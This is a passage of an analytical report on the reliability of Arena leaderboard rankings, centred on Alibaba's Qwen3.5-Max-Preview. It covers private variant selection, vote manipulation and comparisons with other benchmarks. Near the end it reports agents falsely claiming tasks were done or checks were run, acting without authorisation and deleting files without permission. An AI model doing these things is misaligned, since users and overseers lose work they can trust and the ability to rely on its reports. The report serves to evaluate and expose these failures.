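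The preview's exact rank was even less secure than its lead over ByteDance. At least five other models scored between 1461 and 1465, and reversing six votes would move the preview's score by about one point, so a few users with different tastes could have moved it by several places.

The preview's tenth place on expert prompts was even less secure. If that score came from around 240 votes, reversing one vote would shift it by about 3 points. When Arena launched the category, the top 30 models were spread over 84 points, or about 3 points per place, so reversing one vote could have moved the preview up or down a place.

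The claim that the preview belonged to the upper group of models was much better supported. Claude Opus 4.1, near the bottom of the top 30, had 1447 points. Lowering the preview to that score would take about 105 reversals, which is more than three standard deviations.

Arena's margins of error may also be somewhat too narrow. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance in votes was 1.71 times what would be expected from independent votes under the Bradley-Terry model in the older data, and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. If Arena's formula does not already allow for this, its margins should be 31 per cent wider based on the older data, or 6 per cent wider based on the 2025 data.

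With the smaller correction, the preview's 11-point March lead over Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 Thinking would about equal its margin of error, while the 12-point leads over ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.5-397B would still exceed theirs. With the larger correction, none of the preview's March leads over its Chinese rivals or Qwen3.5-397B would be statistically significant. By May, when the preview had 16,065 votes, all of those leads would exceed their margins of error with the smaller correction. With the larger one, only the 9-point lead over GLM-5 would fall short, by a fraction of a point.

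## Private testing, selective publication and manipulated votes

The margins of error discussed so far assume that a developer submits one model and accepts its score, and that people vote for the answer they prefer. But Arena's rules allow a company to test several versions in private and release the one voters like best, and no rule can fully prevent people from voting to push a favourite up the leaderboard.

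### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the same as the public version. When they tried that version, they noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had been winning battles.

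Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the experimental model consistently wrote longer and more engaging answers than the public one. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site and promised to update its policies.

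Users probably did prefer the experimental model's answers, but the score was for a model that Meta's customers could not get. This mismatch did not require any dishonest votes, and more votes would have narrowed the margin of error without revealing it.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They had begun asking questions after one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models did.

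"The Leaderboard Illusion" covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and draws on about 2 million battles. Most of these came from Arena's published data. The researchers also had about 197,000 conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, and 5,800 battles they collected from the site themselves between January and March 2025. They found the private variants by recording what the models in this last set answered about their identity.

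Google had ten private variants in that period, and Reka, a small start-up, had one. The researchers found none from academic labs. They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's image-understanding leaderboard, which brought Meta's total to 43. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider, without naming Meta, that tested 27 variants and then released one that ranked second.

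The researchers could count the private variants but not see their scores, so they could not measure how much Meta or Google had gained. Both companies had used an option that Arena offered, so 404 Media went beyond the evidence when it wrote in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that powerful companies had "frequently manipulated" the ranking.

Singh and colleagues said that Arena had not disclosed the policy allowing that option. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and LMSYS (2024) did describe such tests, including the developer's right to withdraw a model. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

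Arena denied favouring big companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. Since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including those that handle images, which was two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is a fair answer to the charge of formal favouritism, but the policy didn't help small labs that didn't know about it.

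### How choosing the best variant raises a score

Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it published a score only for the model that a company released, so no company could simply report its highest test result. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a company could test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. Arena tells users that a code-named model joins the leaderboard only if it meets both the company's criteria for release and Arena's requirements.

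Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 4.6 points. This is the standard error behind Qwen3.5-Max-Preview's margin of ±9 in March, since 9 divided by 1.96 is about 4.6. By luck, some variants will score above their true strength and others below it. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average:

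$$1.54 \times 4.6 \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

The company releases that variant, and its published score is about 7 points too high, even though every vote was honest. This overstatement grows slowly with the number of variants.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points |
| 27 | 9.2 points |
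| 50 | 10.3 points |

Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits this calculation well. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They write in one place that ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another that twenty raise it by about 50. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces in a few thousand votes. Arena was right about the size of the effect for equally good variants.

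Real variants differ, however. If the true strengths of the ten had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 17 points above the average variant's true strength:

$$1.54 \times \sqrt{4.6^2 + 10^2} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

About 14 of those points would be a real advantage and 3 would be luck. Arena argued that helping companies find their best models is good, and this calculation partly supports that, since most of the gain is real. But the 14 points measure only how much more Arena's voters like that variant, and in Maverick's case voters liked emoji and long answers.

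Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They submitted two copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit from noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

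Votes cast after the choice are free of this bias, because the company can no longer select on them. If Arena adds *k* fresh votes to 4,300 old ones, the average excess in the ten-variant example falls to

$$7.1 \times \frac{4300}{4300 + k}$$

The excess drops to about 3.5 points after another 4,300 votes and to 1.9 points after 11,800, shrinking faster than the margin of error. Arena's claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" is therefore reasonable for a model that stays on the site, but less reasonable for one that gets news coverage in its first week.

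Some of the excess remains as long as the old votes count. Arena can remove it by discarding those votes. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, not including the text leaderboard, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason for the change.

### Unequal shares of battles and data

A company that runs its own model also sees every prompt Arena sends to it, so more battles give it more examples of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7 per cent and 41 fully open-source models 8.9 per cent.

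Arena replied that open models made up 40.9 per cent and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the researchers' two open groups add up to 38.6 per cent, so the two sides nearly agreed on the numbers and differed mainly over which models to call "open".

Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34 per cent of battles, compared with 3.3 per cent for Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Its reweighting of battles limits the effect on scores but does not change which companies receive the prompts. Private variants also bring in prompts, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three.

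Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 87.8 per cent of the open-weight models and 80 per cent of the proprietary ones. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts, which can distort the ranking if users' requests later change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

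To find out whether Arena data could help a developer, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, keeping the amount of training the same and varying only the share of examples from Arena. They tested each copy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, and on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o choosing between the copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

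| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The models had become better at the sort of thing Arena's users ask, with no sign of broader improvement. Those users favour some subjects over others, and the researchers mention a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word the next month.

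Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, and that the 112 per cent gain therefore does not apply to its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models, and it might not hold for a model trained on prompts so similar to the test. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data improves a model's Arena ranking, but the size of the benefit is unknown. It may be smaller for large companies, which already have plenty of chat data, since most of the gain came from raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 30 per cent.

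### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Judging by its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena fully adopted one and largely did not follow the two most important.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers get results privately and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Any developer can test several, with no fixed limit |
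| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances for public models, but more battles for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list, which Arena promised from June 2025 |

In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly permitted testing several variants for the first time. In the same version, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. The April 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data".

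In its reply to the paper, Arena had said that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The preliminary label it introduced that September is broader, covering any model that a company tested anonymously before release, but Arena does not say how many fresh votes are enough to remove it.

By April 2026 Arena also had a rule for cases like Maverick. If a company lists a model early and then releases a different one, Arena removes the entry until it can evaluate the public version. To limit private variants' share of the site's traffic, another rule requires every battle to include at least one public model and at least 20 per cent of battles to be between two public models.

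### Manipulated votes

Voters can also deliberately distort a ranking. Fleisig and colleagues used just over 100,000 published Arena votes on 55 models to calculate how far a dishonest campaign could raise a chosen model if it added up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the total, or ten models.

| Tactic | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Voting to help the chosen model, whichever answer is better | 20 places |
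| Voting honestly, but only on prompts that suit the chosen model | 15 places |
| Entering extra models that the chosen one beats and its rivals do not | 15 places |
| Combining extra models with favourable prompts | 45 places |

Votes can help a model even in battles where it does not appear. The Bradley-Terry model in effect ranks models by their average chance of beating the others, so a loss for a close rival is almost as useful as a win for the model being promoted. Election researchers call this method the Borda count and have long known how to exploit it. Kiribati uses it in some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research documenting tactical voting and tactical nominations there.

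The largest rises are worst cases, and adding ten models typically raised the favoured model by one to seven places. Models just below a tight cluster were the easiest to raise, because gaining a few points moved them past many others. The preview was in that position in March, when all thirteen models ahead of it were within 38 points.

Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes out of 100,000 were enough to raise a model two or three places. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set, so a text leaderboard with 5 million votes might require up to 100,000 manipulated votes. This is more reassuring for established models than for new ones, whose scores rest on only a few thousand votes. For ethical reasons, they did not manipulate votes on the live site, so they did not test whether Arena would have caught them.

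Earlier studies focused on campaigns that identify a chosen model's answers and then vote for them. Fleisig and colleagues credit Min and colleagues (2025) with extending the manipulation to battles that don't include the chosen model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later promoted or demoted particular models with fewer votes than Min's method needed.

Arena's main defences are filters for unusual voters and for prompts that ask a model to identify itself. The second filter is limited because models also have recognisable styles. Fleisig and colleagues could identify open-weight models from their answers with more than 80 per cent precision, though they did much worse with proprietary ones. They recommend verified accounts and checks for voters whose choices always benefit the same model. They knew of no existing protection against extra models or one-sided prompts, because the votes are honest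 in both cases.

The researchers also tested a change to the formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. The change reduced the largest rise produced by ten extra models from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Giving equal weight to different groups of prompts might help against one-sided prompting, but the researchers did not report testing this.

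### Was Qwen3.5-Max-Preview tested in private?

Alibaba almost certainly tested the preview on Arena under another name before 19 March. CometAPI reports that its score was labelled preliminary, and the number of votes also suggests earlier testing. The preview had about 4,300 votes soon after its debut, but gained only around 200 a day over the next eight weeks. At that rate, the first 4,300 would have taken about three weeks, although Arena may have shown the model more often at the start. The preview's code name does not seem to be public.

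There is no evidence showing whether Alibaba tested many variants and picked the best, because Arena does not publish how many variants a company tests. Singh and colleagues name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries of private testing, but their data ended almost a year before the preview's debut.

Selection could have greatly affected the headline result. If Alibaba had chosen the preview from ten equally good variants, its true score would have been about 1457 on average, below the 1462 of ByteDance's model. However, ByteDance's model was also a preview and may have benefited from selection too.

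Luck in choosing a variant probably contributed little to the preview's score of 1464, however many variants Alibaba tried. The preview gained roughly 11,800 votes between March and May, too late to influence Alibaba's choice. On their own, those votes imply a score of about 1465, with a margin of about 5.5 points. A true score of 1457 is outside that range.

New votes cannot rule out that the preview was tuned to please Arena's voters, like Maverick, because a model tuned this way would continue to do well with them. The preview ranks higher without style control, but this is only weak evidence of such tuning because many ordinary models also write long or heavily formatted answers. Arena's rules also let it share conversations from private tests with the developer, so Alibaba may have had data to learn from, but it is not known whether Alibaba used any.

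Users noticed that Meta's two models differed because they could try the released one. Nobody could make that comparison for Alibaba, which appears never to have released a finished Qwen3.5-Max. A month after the debut, an Arena list that AITNT News copied still gave no price or maximum input length for the preview. Visitors to Arena could still get the preview by chance in battles.

It is unclear which rule allowed Arena to list such a model. The mid-2025 policy accepted only models with downloadable weights, a public programming interface or a widely accessible public service. LMArena stated the rule in another post as "Only publicly released models with longer-term support get ranked." The April 2026 policy includes the exception for early releases, but requires the model to be made public within two weeks. Arena may have introduced that exception before March. If so, the deadline for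 the preview would have been 2 April, yet the preview was still on the leaderboard in May. Arena may have counted the preview as publicly available, perhaps through one of Alibaba's own services, or it may have had looser rules in March or not enforced the deadline.

Nobody has reported vote manipulation in the preview's favour. Outsiders would have struggled to recognise its answers because they had no copy of the model to compare them with. But reversing about a dozen votes could have erased its lead over ByteDance, and manipulation on that scale would be very hard to detect.

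## What tests other than text votes show

No organisation outside Alibaba appears to have published a scored test of Qwen3.5-Max-Preview. Alibaba Cloud based its announcement on Arena alone, and because it never sold the model or released its weights, outsiders had no obvious way to test it themselves. The next best evidence comes from related models, namely the same-generation, open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and the Max models that came before and after the preview.

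Most of the outside results come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models itself and combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. Each model gets the same tasks, and most of the tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October, with nine tests in four equally weighted groups.

| Group | Tests and their weights |
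|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A persuasive wrong answer can win a battle on Arena, but it gets no credit on FrontierCode or Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode has 132 programming tasks from open-source projects and tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks, and a model passes a task only if its work passes every check.

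Artificial Analysis changes the tests several times a year, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 at its launch in May, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. By August its score was 47, according to the same publisher's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.7 Max* later put it at 29. The score probably fell because the tests had got harder. Qwen4-Max's score of 43, on version 5, is therefore almost certainly a better result than its predecessor's 56.6.

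### Where the index and the votes agree

A fairer comparison uses each model's rank and its distance from rivals on the same version of the index.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Intelligence Index | Text leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | February and March | 45, behind GLM-5 (50) and Kimi K2.5 (47) | Behind the same two models, by 3 points and 1 point |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May | 5th or 7th, and 1st in China | 13th, and 1st in China, as a preview |
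| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 5th, 2 points behind Kimi K3 | 6th, 12 points ahead of Kimi K3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | October and November | 34, as updated in September; 24 behind October's leader | 26th, 43 points behind the leader |
| Qwen4-Max | November | 43, which is 15 behind October's leader | Not in the top 30 |

The two measures agree well on Qwen3.5-397B. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) ranked it third among open-weight models on 17 February, and Arena's voters put the top three in the same order in March. That match could easily be luck, since three models can finish in only six orders and just 3 Arena points separated first from third. But the order was the same in May, when GLM-5's lead over the Qwen model had grown to 11 points, more than its margin of error of 6.4.

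The index also shows that Alibaba needed a better flagship. In January, the previous Max model scored 40, behind DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 at 42 each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). Three weeks later, Alibaba gave away a model that scored 5 points higher than its flagship. Kimi K2.5 scored 47 in both comparisons, so the scale probably hadn't changed between them.

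Arena's voters preferred the Max preview to both Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5. The preview would have to score more than 5 points above Qwen3.5-397B to beat GLM-5 on the index too. It might, but 12 Arena points do not convert into any particular number of index points.

Qwen3.7-Max did better on the index than in Arena's text votes. SuanNi, in *Qwen 3.7 Debuts*, reports that the model's preview was the only Chinese model in Arena's top 15, which put Alibaba sixth among companies. On the index, the finished model was fifth or seventh, depending on how one counts versions of the same model with different reasoning settings, and was 0.6 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model* describes it as slightly behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would make Alibaba fourth among companies.

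Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max on the index, while Arena's early voters put Qwen clearly ahead. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives Qwen 56 points and Kimi 57, while DeepLearning.AI gives them 58 and 60, presumably from a different revision of the index. By late November, Kimi was 4 points ahead of Qwen on Arena too, though that lead was within the margin of error.

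The largest disagreement came in the autumn. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on version 5. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September update of Alibaba's model 34, well below the median of 44 for comparable models. On Arena's text leaderboard, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2 points behind Qwen3.8-Max. People chatting with the two models rated them almost equally, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better at science, programming and office tasks.

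### Errors that a voter can miss

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions the model could not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. If *a* is the share of correct answers and *h* the hallucination rate, the published scores fit this formula:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left[a - h(1 - a)\right]$$

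Qwen3.5-397B answered 30 per cent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, which gives a score of −32. Qwen3.7-Max had a score of 14 and a hallucination rate of 23 per cent, which implies that it also answered about 30 per cent correctly. But out of a hundred questions, Qwen3.5-397B gave about 62 wrong answers and declined 8, while Qwen3.7-Max gave about 16 wrong answers and declined 54.

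*Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model* reports that the model's accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points as it declined to answer questions more often, so it was withholding some answers that it would have got right.

Chat votes are a poor way to detect this kind of difference. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so a confident made-up answer may look more helpful to them than a refusal. GLM-5 scored −1 on the same test and Kimi K2.5 scored −11, far better than Qwen3.5-397B's −32, yet in March the three models were within 3 points of each other on Arena. The Qwen model's other strengths may have made up for its errors, or voters may not have noticed them.

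Nobody has published a hallucination rate for the Max preview, but it may have had the same tendency to hallucinate as its smaller relative. That would matter more to someone looking up a tax rule than a 12-point lead on Arena.

### Long tasks and Alibaba's own claims

Arena battles usually end after a few answers, but companies increasingly want models that can work for hours. Alibaba says that in its own test, Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours improving a piece of chip software without human help. The model made 1,158 tool calls, tested 432 versions of the code and produced one that ran about ten times faster than a standard version. When DeepLearning.AI reported the result, Artificial Analysis had not yet tried the model on its benchmark of long-running tasks.

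Alibaba's benchmark results for Qwen3.5-397B need the same caution. The Hugging Face model card, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, compares it with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's previous Max model. A company that publishes its own comparison chooses the tests, the rivals and often the settings. The results may well be accurate, but Artificial Analysis provides better evidence because it applies the same procedure to every company's models.

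Outside tests support Alibaba's claims that Qwen3.8-Max made progress on long tasks. GDPval-AA compares models' work on jobs such as preparing presentations and analyses, and rates the models on an Elo scale. Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,739 points, 468 more than Qwen3.7-Max. If the scale works like Arena's, the newer model should win about 94 per cent of comparisons with the older one. Its lead was much smaller on the text leaderboard, where it was 22 points ahead of the Qwen3.7-Max preview in early August, which implies a win rate of only 53 per cent.

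According to The Decoder, Qwen3.8-Max achieved its result by taking 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and processing fifteen times as many input tokens. The September update was also slow, taking 43 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index against a median of 12. It cost $10.03 per task, although Alibaba's price per output token was below the median. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost a cent more per task and scored 58, compared with 34 for the September update.

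### What votes do better

Arena's main advantage over fixed tests is that its users keep writing new prompts, so a model cannot memorise the answers in advance. Singh and colleagues found that some prompts recur, but a model trained on old prompts would still get mostly new ones.

Test makers have to remove or hide questions to get the same protection. For version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy or were public. It also cut 30 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Private test sets or withheld answers now account for 60 per cent of the index. This makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the questions for mistakes.

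Changing the tests can change the result, too. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the gap was 12 points. For that version, Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Both figures are valid because each describes performance on a particular set of tasks. By contrast, the Arena scores of models that stayed on the leaderboard changed by only a few points between March and November.

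Votes also cover tasks that the index mostly leaves out, such as making a difficult email kinder. That task has no single correct answer, and the person who has to send the email is a reasonable judge of the result.

### Language models as judges

Some benchmarks replace the voters with a language model, which is cheaper and faster. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this reproduces Arena's order. The study used 22 models' answers to 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts from the Arena-Hard 2.0 benchmark. Five judge models each compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, for a total of 173,250 comparisons per judge, and the researchers turned the verdicts into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model.

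Like Oyarhoseini and colleagues, they measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings place in the same or the opposite order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{same} - \text{opposite}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on three pairs out of four. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs and have a tau near 0.

| Judge | Tau with Arena's order | Pairs in the same order |
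|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 67% |

This is much weaker than the 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and Arena that Singh and colleagues relied on, though that figure came from an earlier version of the benchmark and is not directly comparable with tau. Even so, a judge that orders a quarter of the pairs differently from Arena's voters cannot show whether Qwen3.5-Max-Preview belonged in fourteenth or twentieth place.

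Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one reference model rather than with every other model. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, this gave an average tau of 0.48, but the worst reference, OpenAI's o3, gave only 0.32. o3 was the strongest model in the study and beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a middling model as the reference.

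The paper also calculates that this method would need between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts to reliably detect a model that wins 55 per cent of decisive comparisons, but the benchmark has only 750. A 55 per cent win rate is roughly the advantage the Arena leader had over Alibaba's preview in March.

Some of the disagreement may come from Arena, where the order of closely matched models is also uncertain. The study also used older models and only open-weight judges, so a stronger proprietary judge might do better.

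### Websites and working sessions

Arena also has a web-development leaderboard, where users vote on websites that the models build. Users can spot a broken page more easily than a false statement in an essay. Qwen3.8-Max entered this leaderboard in fourth place in August with 1667 points. By the week to 22 November, IT之家 listed it 21st with 1670 points, another case of a model keeping its score while newer ones passed it.

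Qwen4-Max did better, entering that week in ninth place with a score of 1751±16. It was 73 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Qwen4-Max should win about 40 per cent of battles between the two. The next Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 68 points behind Qwen4-Max, a gap nearly four times its margin of error. On the text leaderboard, only 6 points separated the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu.

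Agent Arena, launched on 4 June, drops the vote between two answers altogether. Users give an agent a job, such as debugging a program or researching a market, and Arena chooses at random which model will run it. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks, and the average session included about 16 uses of a tool. Arena started with five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour |
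|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as a success |
| Praise or complaint | Messages of praise outnumber complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepts a fix after correcting the model |
| Bash recovery | The model recovers quickly from a failed command |
| Tool hallucination | The model does not call tools that do not exist |

For each signal *Y*, Arena estimates how much better sessions go with a particular model *m* than with one drawn at random from all the models:

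$$\text{effect}_m = E[Y \mid m] - E[Y \mid \text{random model}]$$

The model's net improvement is the average over the signals. Because assignment is random, a model cannot score well just by attracting users with easy jobs. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions.

Two of the original signals had flaws that Arena later corrected. Steerability gave a model credit for fixing its mistakes but not for avoiding them, so on 30 September Arena began counting turns that needed no correction. The bash signal left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Since 12 October, Arena has measured failures per command, using a language model to determine what counts as a failure, according to its changelog. Arena updated its definitions again on 18 November.

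Qwen4-Max entered Agent Arena in 18th place with a net improvement of 7.3 per cent, compared with 27.4±3.0 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model in IT之家's list, ahead of Tencent's Hy4 (6.1) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (3.9). If the margins for Qwen and Kimi were also about 3 points, the difference between them was too small to be sure which did better. The Intelligence Index ranks Kimi above Qwen, 46 to 43.

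Agent Arena still depends heavily on what users notice, because three of its five original signals come from their reactions. A user who approves a spreadsheet without checking the formulas counts as satisfied. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls bluffing.

The Alignment Index, which Arena added on 8 October, compares 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions. It directly measures failures such as acting without authorisation, attributing things to the wrong source and falsely reporting that a task is done. Arena found that newer generations generally did better. It named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers but no Qwen model, and Qwen4-Max was not yet out. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had never run.
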